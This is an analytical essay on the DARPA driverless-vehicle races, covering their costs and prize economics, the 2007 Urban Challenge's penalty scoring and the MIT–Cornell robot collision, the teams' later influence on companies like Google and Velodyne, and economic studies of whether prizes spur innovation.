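DARPA spent about $7.8 million running the event and $2 million on the prize, so the prize was about a fifth of the total. The running costs covered the site visits, surveys of the route and its wildlife, 30 pickup trucks to follow the vehicles and a radio network with towers on four hilltops. More than 200 people worked on the final two weeks. DARPA does not list the pay of the 100 or so government employees who took part, so the full cost was probably higher.

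Divided among all 195 applicants, the prize comes to $10,256 each. Divided among the 43 semi-finalists, it comes to $46,512, and among the 23 finalists, $86,957. These averages are p × V in the entry formula for a team with an average chance of winning. Teams that passed a stage therefore had better odds before they decided how much more to spend, and those that failed could stop spending.

Even so, the cash prize alone would not have justified most of the known budgets. The table draws on PBS's team profiles, including *Meet the Teams*, *Blue Team* and *Team Jefferson*.

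| Team | Reported budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Team (KAT-5) | $650,000 | Fourth |
| Indy Robot Racing Team | $400,000 | Did not qualify |
| Blue Team | $193,000 | Did not qualify |
| Princeton University | $125,000 | Stopped at 9.4 miles |
| Virginia Tech, two vehicles | Under $20,000 in cash, plus about $100,000 in donated equipment | Stopped at 39 and 44 miles |
| Team Jefferson | About $90,000, a third of it for travel | Did not qualify |

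Together these teams spent nearly $1.6 million on seven vehicles, or about $225,000 per vehicle. If that average held for all 43 semi-finalists, they spent about $9.7 million in total, nearly five times the prize. That ratio is within the range that Kudymowa and colleagues guessed for large prizes. But DARPA spent about as much as the teams did once the cost of the event is included, so its leverage looks much lower by that measure.

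The estimate is rough and may well be too low, because it leaves out the 152 applicants who never reached the NQE, most of the volunteers' time and some of the richest teams. Carnegie Mellon had more than 100 people working on its two vehicles, and PBS lists their budget as "Priceless" instead of giving a figure. Stanford's backers included Volkswagen, Intel and a venture capital firm.

Money helped, but it did not determine how the teams ranked. Both of Virginia Tech's cheap vehicles went much farther than Princeton's, and the $400,000 Indy vehicle never started. KAT-5 had three laser units, compared with Stanley's five, and finished 16 minutes behind H1ghlander, according to Tom's Hardware's *Money isn't everything to mastering the Grand Challenge*.

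The Gray Team would have needed about a one-in-three chance of winning for the prize alone to justify the $650,000 it spent. Nobody at the Gray Insurance Company knew anything about robotics a year before the race, according to PBS's *A Triumph for New Orleans*, and three-quarters of the team lost their homes to hurricanes in the weeks before it. A committee awarding grants in 2004 could well have chosen Carnegie Mellon or Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, which between them took the first three places, but it would have been very unlikely to choose an insurance company.

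## The 2007 Urban Challenge: putting safe driving into the score

The desert races had tested whether a vehicle could follow a road on which little else was moving. On 1 May 2006, DARPA (2006) announced a third race, the Urban Challenge, in which vehicles would carry out simulated supply missions in a mock town. Each vehicle had to cover 60 miles in under six hours while merging into traffic, crossing busy intersections and obeying traffic laws. DARPA said that safe operation in traffic was essential to the military's plans for driverless vehicles. It had ranked eligible vehicles in the desert finals only by time, but in the Urban Challenge it would also score how they drove.

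Sixty miles in six hours is an average of 10 mph, about half Stanley's speed across the desert. The course was difficult because of the traffic, which Norman Whitaker, who managed the programme for DARPA, considered the biggest obstacle the contests had yet added, according to Route Fifty's *Drive time* (2007). In the desert, a vehicle could usually slow down when its estimate of the road was uncertain, but in an intersection it had to predict quickly what other vehicles would do, and stopping in the wrong place could cause an accident.

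The race took place on 3 November 2007 at the former George Air Force Base in Victorville, California. Eleven driverless vehicles shared the streets with thirty Ford Tauruses, which DARPA had fitted with safety cages and given to professional drivers. A chase vehicle with an E-stop control followed each robot, so more than 50 vehicles were on the course at once, by DARPA's count. The course was still simpler than a real town. It had no pedestrians, traffic lights or bumper-to-bumper traffic, according to *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009), the winning team's account of its car.

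DARPA kept part of the test hidden, as it had in 2005. Finalists received a digital map of the streets shortly before the race, but did not learn which checkpoints to visit, or in what order, until five minutes before their vehicles set off.

### Grants alongside the prize

Teams could enter on one of two tracks. On the funded track, teams submitted proposals for up to $1 million in development money, and in return the government received limited licence rights to the technology it funded. Eleven groups received this funding, according to The Future of Things. On the other track, teams received no development grant and qualified much as they had in 2005. The 2006 announcement promised these teams $50,000 for reaching the NQE and $100,000 for reaching the final.

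DARPA said it wanted to speed up development and ensure the widest possible participation. Grants alone would probably have missed an entrant like the Gray Insurance Company, and a prize alone would have favoured teams with rich sponsors. The Register's *Feds pony up $3.5m for robot race* reports that the most successful vehicles cost well over $1 million, mostly in donated equipment.

The licence terms put off at least one team. Tom's Hardware's *DARPA Urban Challenge to have multiple cash prizes* reports that the team declined the money because its sponsor, a large aerospace firm, would presumably earn more by keeping the technology to itself. Urmson and colleagues think it helped that the grants were limited, because teams still had to find corporate sponsors, which built ties between universities and industry. Their own team's sponsors included General Motors, Caterpillar and Continental.

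DARPA first offered $2 million, $500,000 and $250,000 for the top three places, but its authority to pay cash prizes expired when Congress passed the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2007. That authority would have run out five weeks before the race anyway. DARPA planned to give trophies instead, according to New Atlas (2006), until Kenneth Krieg, an under secretary of defense, approved new cash prizes in December 2006. First place stayed at $2 million, but second rose to $1 million and third to $500,000.

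The contest was no longer winner-takes-all, and its $3.5 million in prizes made the average team's expected prize much larger than in 2005. The prize money came to about $39,000 for each of the 89 applicants, $100,000 for each of the 35 semi-finalists and $318,000 for each of the 11 finalists. The amount per finalist was more than three times that in 2005, but still much less than a leading vehicle cost.

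DARPA offered 11 teams grants of up to $1 million each, which could have cost it up to $11 million, about three times the prize money. The teams from Carnegie Mellon, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Cornell University acknowledged DARPA funding in their papers, so at least three of the six finishers had it. The Urban Challenge is therefore weak evidence of what a prize can do without grants.

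### Three qualifying courses

DARPA again selected teams in stages, first reviewing their papers and videos and then visiting their sites. It invited 35 teams to an eight-day NQE at the base, where it had laid more than four miles of concrete barriers to make three courses. Each course tested a different part of urban driving.

Course A was a tight loop with traffic in both directions. Each vehicle had to judge when a gap was large enough to turn across the traffic or merge into it, then go without waiting too long. Urmson and colleagues write that this course was the hardest for many vehicles because it required the most reasoning about moving objects. The human drivers sounded their horns to alert officials to aggressive driving. The robots hit only one traffic vehicle in eight days, and DARPA cited this as a sign of progress.

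Course B was 2.8 miles long and had no moving traffic. It tested whether a vehicle could stay in its lane, get through a section of parked cars and obstacles nicknamed "The Gauntlet", and pull into and back out of an assigned parking space.

Course C had four-way stops, where a vehicle had to work out which car had arrived first and take its turn. Officials arranged the other cars differently at each stop. They then blocked the road, and the vehicle had to recognise the blockage, make a U-turn and find another route.

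Nuit Blanche's *Small summary of what DARPA's Urban Challenge entails* (2007) lists DARPA's evaluation criteria, which included collisions, speed limits, stop lines, following distance, precedence at intersections and "excess delay". The delay criterion meant that a vehicle could also fail by being too cautious. Without it, a team could have avoided most of the other faults by programming its vehicle to wait until the road was empty.

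DARPA chose 11 finalists from the combined scores. It had checked a range of driving skills before the race, but mostly one at a time and with human drivers in the surrounding traffic. In the final, the robots had to deal with many other robots for the first time.

### Converting unsafe driving into time

In 2003, DARPA had considered adding time for rule violations in the desert and decided to disqualify offenders instead. In 2007 it used both methods. Officials could remove a vehicle for an unsafe or illegal manoeuvre, and they converted lesser faults into time penalties. Such penalty scoring can be written as

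adjusted time = T + w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …

where T is the time the vehicle took, n₁ is the number of infractions of one type, w₁ is the time added for each of them, and so on for the other types.

The penalty weights help determine whether an unsafe act improves a team's score. Suppose a car saves 20 seconds each time it fails to stop at a stop line. If the penalty is 15 seconds, a team that cares only about winning should program its car not to stop. If the penalty is 60 seconds, the car should stop, unless officials notice fewer than one in three violations. Penalty scoring therefore depends on good detection as well as sensible weights.

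DARPA put a lot of effort into detecting infractions. According to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007), 150 officials judged the driving against the 2007 California Driver Handbook. A circling aircraft recorded footage accurate to about half a metre, which officials could check against incident reports from the ground. The officials reviewed the infractions and run times overnight and announced the result the next morning.

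The penalty weights were less open to inspection. Sofge (2007), who covered the race for *Popular Mechanics*, reports that DARPA posted no list of penalties and reserved the right to change their weights after the race, because nobody had held such a contest before. Sofge called the process "secretive and unabashedly subjective". Keeping the weights secret had one useful effect, because a team can't calculate whether an infraction is worthwhile without knowing the penalty. But it also meant that teams could not check their scores and DARPA could in principle have chosen weights to suit a preferred winner.

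### Did penalties decide the order?

Boss, a converted Chevrolet Tahoe from Carnegie Mellon's team, won the $2 million. Stanford's Junior came second and Virginia Tech's Odin third. Vehicles from MIT, Cornell and the University of Pennsylvania also completed the course.

DARPA has published conflicting accounts of the finish. Its original page has Junior crossing the line first, at 1:43 p.m., and Boss a minute later. Its later timeline has Boss crossing first, at 1:43, and Junior 19 minutes later. The original version is more likely to be right, since New Atlas (2007) also reported from the race that Junior finished ahead of Boss. The starts were staggered and Boss left well after Junior, so it could cross the line second and still have the shorter time. The 19 minutes in the later timeline seems to be the difference in run times rather than the gap at the finish line.

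Urmson and colleagues also give the margin as nineteen minutes, with Odin a further seven minutes behind. Penalties probably account for very little of the winner's lead. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Racing Wins $2M DARPA Urban Challenge*, DARPA's director, Tether, said that many of the robots had made good decisions, which left speed as the determining factor.

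The reported speeds support this. Boss averaged about 14 mph and Junior about 13 mph. At those speeds, the two cars would be 17 to 20 minutes apart over the published course lengths, which range from 52 to 60 miles. This estimate is rough because the speeds are rounded. But New Atlas reported a lead of more than 20 minutes on the evening of the race, before officials had finished assessing the infractions, and the official margin the next day was almost the same.

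The reason Junior placed second and Odin third is less clear. Junior lost time to a software bug that twice sent it in a loop through one part of the course. Odin had a large satellite-positioning error and drove partly off the road for short periods, which officials might well have penalised. They finished only seven minutes apart, so penalties could have mattered, but DARPA announced only the order, not how it treated each fault.

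Safety had a clearer effect on which vehicles finished at all. By mid-morning, DARPA had removed almost half the field for various reasons. TerraMax, the large truck that had finished fifth in the desert, went astray in a car park and stopped just short of a building. Tether said officials removed it "because it was about ready to knock the building down". The University of Central Florida's car left the road and drove into a carport. Among the vehicles that remained, the fastest won. Members of Boss's own team admitted to Sofge that Junior drove more like a good human driver, and described Boss as a car programmed to win.

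A collision did not necessarily ruin a team's result. Tether confirmed that MIT had ranked fourth, although its car, Talos, had touched two other robots during the race.

### Seven encounters between robots

One of those collisions is unusually well documented because the two teams involved investigated it together. In *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened*, Fletcher, Teller and colleagues (2008) also listed every robot-to-robot collision or close call they could find in about six hours of racing, seven in total.

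| Time into race | Vehicles | What happened | DARPA's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h 00 min | Skynet (Cornell), XAV-250, Ben (Pennsylvania) | Skynet pulled out to pass a queue and met two oncoming robots in turn | Paused Skynet and XAV-250, then Skynet again |
| 1 h 30 min | Ben, Knight Rider (Central Florida) | Ben began changing lanes towards a spot where Knight Rider had stopped | Paused Ben in time |
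| 2 h 00 min | Caroline, Talos (MIT) | Caroline turned left across Talos's path | Paused both |
| 3 h 00 min | Caroline, Talos | The two collided in an open area without lanes | Paused both after contact |
| 4 h 00 min | Odin (Virginia Tech), Talos | Both stopped at an intersection, then both drove into it | None; Talos braked and swerved |
| 4 h 30 min | Skynet, Talos | The two collided at an intersection | Paused Talos 0.4 seconds before contact |
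| 5 h 20 min | Talos, Ben | Talos turned left across Ben's path | None; Ben stopped |

The list is probably incomplete. Fletcher and colleagues drew on the race webcast and vehicle logs, and their own two cars appear in six of the seven incidents. The remaining incident was on the webcast. Close calls between other robots, away from the cameras, would have been easier to miss, so Talos's presence in five incidents may reflect the available data as well as its driving.

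Even DARPA's official history is less complete than this one. DARPA calls the bump between the Cornell and MIT cars the first true accident of the day, but Talos and Caroline had collided about an hour and a half earlier.

### Why Talos and Skynet collided

The sixth incident happened at a turn onto a one-way road. Skynet's driving seemed erratic to spectators. It entered the intersection, stopped, backed up, moved forward a little and stopped again. Talos, which had been behind Skynet and its chase vehicle, passed both on the left and then cut in sharply to the right. Skynet started forward at the same moment, and the two cars touched at walking pace. Both were only scraped and went on to finish.

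Fletcher and colleagues identify three causes. Each involved both cars, though in different ways.

The first was the difficulty of turning sensor readings into objects. A laser scanner measures points, and software must group those points into objects and determine whether each one is moving. Cornell's software did this by estimating probabilities, and it sometimes assigned readings to the wrong object. As Skynet made its turn, one of these errors created a phantom obstacle in its lane. The phantom disappeared after about two seconds, but by then Skynet had braked hard and its software had classified the lane as blocked, so it backed up.

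MIT's software made the opposite kind of error. When a car drives past a gap between two objects, the part of a wall visible through the gap changes, and the wall can seem to move. To avoid false alarms like this, the team had its software report an object as moving only if it exceeded 3 metres per second (about 7 mph). Skynet was moving at about half that speed, so Talos's software treated it as a group of stationary objects and planned a path close around it.

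The second cause of the collision was that Talos failed to anticipate what the other car would do. A person who sees a car stopped in an intersection expects it to start moving. Talos's software could not infer this because it had no category for vehicles, only for stationary and moving obstacles. An earlier version had one, but when DARPA visited the team in June 2007, sensor noise made the software briefly lose track of a car and then register it as a new arrival, so Talos went out of turn. The team removed the category to prevent such mistakes.

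Skynet's software didn't predict Talos's movements either. It ignored Talos as Talos came alongside, because Talos was outside Skynet's lane and not blocking the way ahead. Skynet's side sensors provided only weak position data and no speed data. Skynet began tracking Talos as a moving object about a second before the collision, when there was no longer room to avoid it.

The third cause was that both programs gave too much weight to staying in lane and too little to keeping away from other vehicles. Cornell's software drew the lane as straight lines between DARPA's map points. On a sharp bend, these lines left out part of the real road, and concrete barriers took up much of the rest. Skynet therefore kept stopping in an intersection that was largely clear. Talos cut in front of it to enter the next lane at the correct angle. When the gap closed, Talos's emergency program still treated the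 edge of the lane as a limit, although crossing it would have been much less dangerous than hitting a car.

The qualifying courses had encouraged this behaviour. Both teams had tuned their cars to get into lane quickly because Course A required them to merge in front of oncoming traffic. The cars drove the same way on a one-way road, where there was no oncoming traffic to avoid.

Talos also had an ordinary bug that made its lane about 3 metres too wide. Without the bug, it would have waited behind Skynet's chase vehicle. Fletcher and colleagues consider this the least interesting of the faults because better testing could have caught it. The other faults reflected trade-offs. If MIT had lowered the speed threshold, for example, Talos would have detected Skynet's movement but also reacted to more walls that only seemed to move.

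Small changes in Skynet's movement could have prevented the collision. Talos would have got past if Skynet had stayed still, and its software would have recognised a moving vehicle and given way if Skynet had moved faster than 3 metres per second. Fletcher and colleagues conclude that the accident arose from the combination of the two cars' assumptions, and they point out that both cars had handled many similarly complex situations. Testing either car alone might therefore never have revealed the problem.

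### Software that never gives up

The scoring may also have contributed to the accident because a stopped car lost time and could be penalised for delay. Teams therefore wrote software to get stopped cars moving again, often by relaxing the rules that normally kept them safe.

Skynet's recovery program first checked that the blockage was real, then backed up or looked for another route. If the car was still stuck, the program widened the lane boundaries and then ignored obstacles, starting with the smallest. The program ran ten times during the race, including just before the collision. Talos would consider passing a stationary vehicle after ten seconds without progress.

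Boss had the same kind of program, which its team designed so that the car "never gives up". Each failed attempt to move raised the level of risk the software would accept. If another car had the right of way at an intersection but no car moved for ten seconds, Boss took precedence and crept forward at up to 5 mph. If Boss had not moved a metre in five minutes, it made a small random movement that might free it or give it a better view.

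This worked well for Boss. Its recovery program handled 17 problems in a total of 11 minutes, and a spectator would not have noticed most of them. In two cases, however, the software wrongly detected traffic blocking the lane and turned the car round, which added two miles to its trip. Accepting more risk to keep going made sense on a closed course with a supervisor in the car behind. On a public street, it might be better for a car to stop and ask for help, but doing so would have hurt Boss's chances of winning this race.

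### Joint publication by rivals

The collision paper has seven authors from MIT and five from Cornell. They used logs from both cars to reconstruct, moment by moment, what each car's software had registered. Either team's logs on their own would have supported a one-sided explanation. In Talos's data, a stationary object suddenly moved into its path, and in Skynet's data, a car appeared from the side a second before the collision.

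MIT also put Talos's race logs online, with videos and the software for viewing them, so that other engineers could check the analysis. This went well beyond the design papers that DARPA had required from every team in 2005. The accident was minor and both teams worked at universities, which probably made sharing easier. Two companies that were selling cars and disputing damages would have had much less reason to share their data.

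### Human intervention and the safety record

DARPA staff paused robots in five of the seven incidents on the list. In three of those five, they intervened before any contact and none followed. In one of the other two, the cars had already touched, and in the other the pause came too late.

Fletcher and colleagues say outright that a pause prevented a collision in only one of the three, the encounter between Ben and Knight Rider, which DARPA had helped to cause. It had paused Knight Rider in the right-hand lane, expecting Ben to pass on the left, but Ben was already moving right. When Caroline turned across Talos's path, Talos had begun an emergency stop before DARPA paused it, so it might have avoided the crash unaided. In the two incidents without a pause, the robots avoided each other unaided.

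A pause protects people and vehicles, but it also keeps anyone from learning whether the car would have crashed. Because DARPA intervened, the race showed how often the cars crashed under close supervision rather than how often they would crash when left alone. Urmson and colleagues add that the cars from Cornell, MIT and Pennsylvania, which took the last three finishing places, all needed some human intervention to complete the course.

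The human drivers also adapted to the robots. Early in the race, Skynet was paused in the wrong lane, and the driver of Ben's chase vehicle drove onto the kerb to get around it, although there was enough room on the road. The drivers of the traffic cars told DARPA afterwards that not being able to make eye contact unnerved them, and that they had watched the robots' front wheels for a sign of where they would go. These drivers were professionals who knew which cars had no driver, and ordinary motorists would presumably have been less careful.

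Fletcher and colleagues judge that, on the whole, the robots drove predictably and safely. That seems fair for a first attempt, but the distances were short. All 11 robots would have driven a total of 660 miles if each had completed its 60, and several covered much less. Even over 660 miles, two collisions is one every 330 miles. If each of the three early pauses prevented another collision, the rate without supervision would have been one every 132 miles, or about one for every two robots that completed the course.

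## What the races changed in the field of driverless vehicles

DARPA held its last race for driverless cars in 2007. The easiest effect to trace since then is where the teams' engineers went to work.

### From the teams to Google and start-ups

In 2009, Google co-founder Larry Page asked Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's entries in 2005 and 2007, to build a driverless-car team at the company. According to New Equipment Digest, Thrun's first hires were all veterans of the Urban Challenge. They included Chris Urmson from Carnegie Mellon's winning team, and Mike Montemerlo and Anthony Levandowski from Stanford's team. Stanford University lists Montemerlo as the software lead for its 2007 car and Levandowski among those who worked on its sensors. By October 2010, Google had about 15 people on the project, and the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2010) counted eight of them with past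 or present ties to the university.

Levandowski's route was less direct. His entry in the earlier races, the Blue Team's robot motorcycle Ghostrider, failed to qualify in 2005 and later went to the Smithsonian Institution. When a television producer asked to borrow it to deliver a pizza, Levandowski offered to build a driverless car for the programme instead. Google, where he was then working on Street View, declined to take part, so he founded a company called Anthony's Robots. It shared engineers and technology with 510 Systems, a start-up he had co-founded. IEEE Spectrum's *The Unknown Start-up That Built Google’s First Self-Driving Car* concludes that 510 Systems largely built Google's car. Google bought both firms in 2011 without announcing it, and its official history emphasised Thrun and the 2005 victory instead. A sponsor that tracked only its prizewinners would have missed much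 of this.

Other veterans founded companies or later led them. Urmson left Google and co-founded Aurora, which develops driverless trucks. Dmitri Dolgov, who worked on path planning for Stanford in 2007, became co-chief executive of Waymo, as Google's project is now called. Buntz credits Carnegie Mellon alumni with seeding the robotaxi companies Cruise and Zoox, but Jesse Levinson, a co-founder of Zoox, came from Stanford's 2007 team.

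The engineers were lucky that Google was interested. General Motors, the lead corporate sponsor of Carnegie Mellon's 2007 team, filed for bankruptcy in 2009, and New Equipment Digest reports that the crisis in the American car industry cut its research funding. Without Google, a rich company outside that industry, many of the engineers might have gone back to other work.

DARPA also hoped to attract students. It told Congress in 2006 that applicants to graduate engineering programmes were citing the race, but it didn't say how many. There is better data on the researchers who took part. Kudymowa and colleagues summarise doctoral research by Sigurdson (2021), which covered more than 1,600 scientists. Sigurdson matched entrants in the 2005 race with similar researchers who hadn't taken part and compared how each group's publishing changed afterwards. Over the following ten years, the number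 of different co-authors that entrants worked with each year rose by 31% relative to the comparison group. Entrants were also more likely to publish with people from other disciplines.

This design controls for fixed differences between the groups, such as a preference for teamwork, but it can't rule out that some people entered because they were already moving into a busier field. Kudymowa and colleagues also say it is unclear how extra collaboration translates into more or better innovation.

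### The spinning laser scanner

The clearest technical product of the races was a scanner built by Team DAD, which never won a race. The team was led by David Hall and his brother Bruce, who ran Velodyne, a subwoofer company. By Velodyne Lidar's account, David Hall decided in February 2005 to enter the second race and had a prototype scanner on the vehicle by September. He was still writing its software on the drive to Las Vegas.

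Hall's prototype was a spinning wheel two feet across with 64 lasers. It measured the surroundings in every direction many times a second, so it could map the terrain on its own. Stanley's software, by contrast, had to combine readings that its fixed scanners took at different moments, which led to phantom obstacles.

Hall then gave up racing to sell the scanner. The commercial version, the HDL-64E, was on five of the six cars that finished the Urban Challenge, including Boss, according to Vision Systems Design's *Velodyne donates lidar and robotic artifacts to Smithsonian*. Google's first prototype used it too.

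The 2005 race gave Hall a reason to build such a sensor in about seven months, and the 2007 race gave him customers who needed it. Somebody would probably have built one eventually without the races. Hall's scanner cost $75,000, which was acceptable for a research vehicle but far too expensive for a family car. Buntz puts the price of comparable sensors in the low hundreds of dollars by 2025, after two decades of competition between manufacturers.

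DARPA's 2006 list of other possible products is less impressive because it consists mostly of plans. For example, one firm intended to miniaturise the stabilised sensor mount from Carnegie Mellon's vehicles for use in satellites and weapons. The Indy Robot Racing Team had demonstrated a standard way to connect sensors to a vehicle's network.

It is also hard to trace later vehicles to the technical papers DARPA published or the race logs MIT put online. Anyone could use them, and they must have saved some engineers from repeating old mistakes, but much of the practical knowledge presumably spread through engineers changing jobs.

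### DARPA's aims and the 2015 goal

DARPA had three aims for the 2005 race: to speed up the technology, to demonstrate a vehicle that could cross rough ground at useful speeds and distances, and to attract people who had not worked with the Defense Department before.

The race succeeded as a demonstration. DARPA considered 15 to 20 mph a realistic speed, and the four vehicles that finished within the time limit averaged between 17.5 and 19.1 mph. The race also attracted newcomers. Most applicants had not entered in 2004, and DARPA's programme managers reported many proposals from people who had never done business with the agency. It is much harder to tell whether the race sped up the technology, because that depends on what would have happened without it.

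These aims served Congress's goal of making a third of operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, which the armed forces came nowhere near meeting. In January 2006, three months after TerraMax finished the desert course, its manufacturer Oshkosh demonstrated a driverless version of a military cargo truck that could carry 16.5 tons. But when DARPA looked back in March 2014, its examples of military work were Oshkosh's TerraMax supply truck for the Marine Corps and continuing development by TORC Robotics, which had worked on Virginia Tech's Odin.

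Future Combat Systems, the Army's plan for a new family of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, was the military programme best placed to use the technology. DARPA had expected the teams' work to benefit it, but the Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2009. A prize could show that a driverless vehicle was possible, but it couldn't make the Army buy thousands of them. DARPA had also chosen the desert route to represent resupply missions rather than combat.

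Amato's *Jump-Starting Innovation* calls the races one of DARPA's most effective quests. That seems right if progress in civilian cars counts, but the effort missed the target set in the law.

### Fifteen years to a public service

Civilian use also took a long time. Waymo opened a driverless ride service to the general public in Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, fifteen years after Stanley crossed the desert and nearly thirteen after the Urban Challenge. By October 2025, according to Buntz, it provided more than 250,000 paid rides a week in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

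Much of what made this possible came after the races. Buntz contrasts the satellite waypoints Stanley followed, accurate to 5 or 10 metres, with modern maps accurate to 5 or 10 centimetres. Stanley's 100,000 lines of code relied on features that engineers chose by hand, while later cars used neural networks trained on huge amounts of driving data. Google also had to pay for more than a decade of development before it had a service to sell. The races helped persuade the company that the attempt was worthwhile, but the prize money was tiny compared with the cost of turning a prototype into a taxi.

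Driverless vehicles are also used away from public roads. Buntz reports that Komatsu's driverless trucks have hauled more than 10 billion tonnes and Caterpillar's about 9.3 billion. Caterpillar sponsored Carnegie Mellon's 2007 team, but that alone doesn't show that the race led to the company's driverless trucks.

### Would it have happened without the prize?

Heidi Williams writes in *Innovation inducement prizes* that the fundamental problem in evaluating a prize is finding a credible estimate of how the technology would have developed without it. Nobody can observe how driverless vehicles would have developed without the 2004 race, so the argument that it changed the field depends on circumstantial evidence.

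The best evidence in the prize's favour is the speed of the improvement. In March 2004 no vehicle got much farther than 7 miles, and nineteen months later five completed a 132-mile course. Cheaper computers and sensors can explain only a small part of that, because hardware does not improve nearly that much in nineteen months. Sandstorm allows a closer comparison because it ran in both races, getting stuck in 2004 and finishing second in 2005.

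The jump in distance exaggerates the jump in ability. Because one disabling failure ended a run, fixing a modest number of faults could turn a vehicle that stopped early into one that finished. But finding and fixing such faults was most of the work, and the set date of the next race gave teams a strong reason to do it. DARPA had designed the contest to produce complete vehicles that worked reliably, because research on separate components did not show whether they would work together.

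Another argument for the prize is that it attracted newcomers such as the Gray Insurance Company and the Hall brothers, whose scanner nearly every leading team used in 2007.

Much of the underlying research predated the races. DARPA had funded work on driverless vehicles at Carnegie Mellon since the 1980s. In 1995, the university's Navlab 5 travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego and steered itself for about 98% of the way, while people on board worked the pedals. In the same year, a group led by Ernst Dickmanns at the Bundeswehr University Munich sent a Mercedes more than 1,000 miles between Munich and Denmark, with the computer doing most of the driving on fast motorways.

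The results also reflected earlier research, with Stanford and Carnegie Mellon taking the top places in both 2005 and 2007. Stanford's 2005 victory was less of an upset than it looks, because Thrun had been an associate professor at Carnegie Mellon and Montemerlo had earned a doctorate there in 2003. People who had worked or trained at Carnegie Mellon therefore led the teams behind all three of the fastest vehicles in the desert. DARPA had already supported the field for twenty years, and it paid the 2005 prize from a budget line that was already funding uncrewed vehicles in the ordinary way.

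This history helps explain who won, but it explains the timing less well. The cars of 1995 could tolerate an occasional computer failure because a person in the driving seat could take over, but the driverless vehicles in the desert could not. Military off-road prototypes were still slow and clumsy in 2002, yet three years later five vehicles crossed a desert. The race is the obvious candidate to explain that improvement.

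In *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles*, Urmson credits organised competitions with motivating a revival of research, but also lists machine learning, large-scale mapping and better sensors among the advances that shaped the field. His own career owed a lot to the races, so his willingness to credit other advances carries some weight. Most of those advances would probably have come anyway, and would have made driverless cars attractive to some large company by the mid-2010s. A plausible guess is that the races brought serious commercial work forward by several years and decided who did it, though the evidence doesn't support a more precise figure.

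### Does the money or the prestige do the work?

Economists have measured the effects of prizes more successfully where they had many to compare. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2011), Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas used the records of the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which tested ploughs, reapers and steam engines at its annual shows. They matched 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards with British patents. Because the society announced its prizes a year ahead, they could test whether a type of machinery attracted more entries and patents in years when the society had offered more for it.

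The society may have chosen types of machinery that were already improving quickly, in which case the patents would have come anyway. Between 1856 and 1872, however, it rotated its prizes among three groups of machinery on a fixed three-year cycle. Inventors' ideas are unlikely to have followed the same cycle, so results from these years are more trustworthy. These are also the only years in which Brunt and colleagues found a statistically significant effect on patents.

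| Change in what the society offered | Increase in entries, 1839–1939 | Increase in patents, 1856–1872 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the prize money | 7% | Under 1% |
| One more medal | 12% | 8% |
| One more medal, allowing for money | 10% | 6%, not significant |
| One more gold medal | 53% | 16% |
| One more gold medal, allowing for money | 22%, not significant | 12% |

Medals appear to have had more effect than cash, but the estimates in the table call for some caution. The society tended to offer cash in the same categories as its gold medals, and several of the medal effects shrink or become statistically uncertain when the calculation accounts for this. It also announced only 16 gold medals in the century, so the gold medal estimates depend on few contests.

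Doubling the number of cash prizes raised entries by about 23%, but raising the average value of the prizes did not increase entries. The typical award was worth about a third of the sale price of a single machine, far too little to pay for developing one. This also fits the idea that inventors mainly wanted the society's mark of quality.

They also checked whether the prizes had merely moved inventors from one kind of machine to another, and found that inventors were no more likely to switch into a category when the society offered prizes for it. Patents increased even among inventors who never entered the shows, perhaps because they learned from the prize list which problems mattered. But some of the overall increase could have come from inventors who patented machines they would otherwise have kept secret, because they were about to show them in public, or who delayed a patent until the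 right year of the cycle.

The Progressive Automotive X Prize, a modern vehicle prize, is a closer comparison with DARPA's, though it has no control group. It promised $10 million for cars that could travel the equivalent of 100 miles on a gallon of petrol and be manufactured in quantity. For *Grand Innovation Prizes*, Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012) observed the contest while it was running, interviewed teams and organisers, and surveyed the entrants repeatedly.

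The contest began with 111 teams and 136 vehicles, according to MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012). An even split of the purse would have been about $90,000 a team. Together the teams spent far more than the purse, and three each spent more than they could have won. The teams said they had entered for publicity, new markets and fun, and winning was not an important motive for many of them.

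This suggests that side benefits, the B in the entry formula, were the main reason teams entered. Survey answers are weak evidence, though, because a team with little hope of winning has good reason to say that it didn't come for the money. The purse may also have helped create the publicity that the teams valued. Scientific American reported that mainstream American carmakers had stayed out, perhaps because they already had publicity and customers.

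Studies of other prizes are less favourable to prestige. Kudymowa and colleagues rely heavily on a study by Jin, Ma and Uzzi of 405 retroactive science prizes. In the five to ten years after an award, the winning topics attracted 40% more publications and 37% more new researchers than comparable topics. This shows that recognition can draw people into a field without a goal announced in advance, but Kudymowa and colleagues also cite the study as evidence that cash prizes do more than honours alone.

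Zorina Khan's *Prestige and Profit* examined several thousand awards that the Royal Society of Arts offered between 1750 and 1850. For much of that time the society refused prizes to patented inventions. Inventors with something valuable to sell typically chose a patent over the society's prizes, despite the prestige.

The DARPA races show traces of each pattern. Applications fell by more than half between 2005 and 2007, even though DARPA raised the total purse and offered development grants. The 2007 task was much harder, and for part of 2006 DARPA planned to award only trophies, so the fall doesn't prove that money was unimportant. But a bigger purse wasn't enough to keep the numbers up. Hall behaved much like Khan's inventors. By 2007 he had a product that other people would pay for, and he sold it to the teams instead of competing with them for $2 million.

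## From finishing a course to showing that a car is safe

Six cars completed the Urban Challenge, but the 60-mile course was far too short to show how often any of them would crash in daily use, and better judging would not have changed that.

### What a clean run shows

In the simple model used above for the desert race, where failures are equally likely on every mile, a car with a small chance p of failing in each mile has a chance of e^(−pn) of driving n miles without a failure. By convention, a tester who wants 95% confidence rules out any failure rate that would have made the clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains possible is therefore given by

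e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3

p ≈ 3/n

After 60 clean miles, this upper bound is 3/60, or one failure every 20 miles. Stanley was about that unreliable in July 2005. A car like that would complete 60 miles without a failure only one time in twenty, but if all 11 finalists in 2007 had been that unreliable, there would still have been a 43% chance of at least one clean run.

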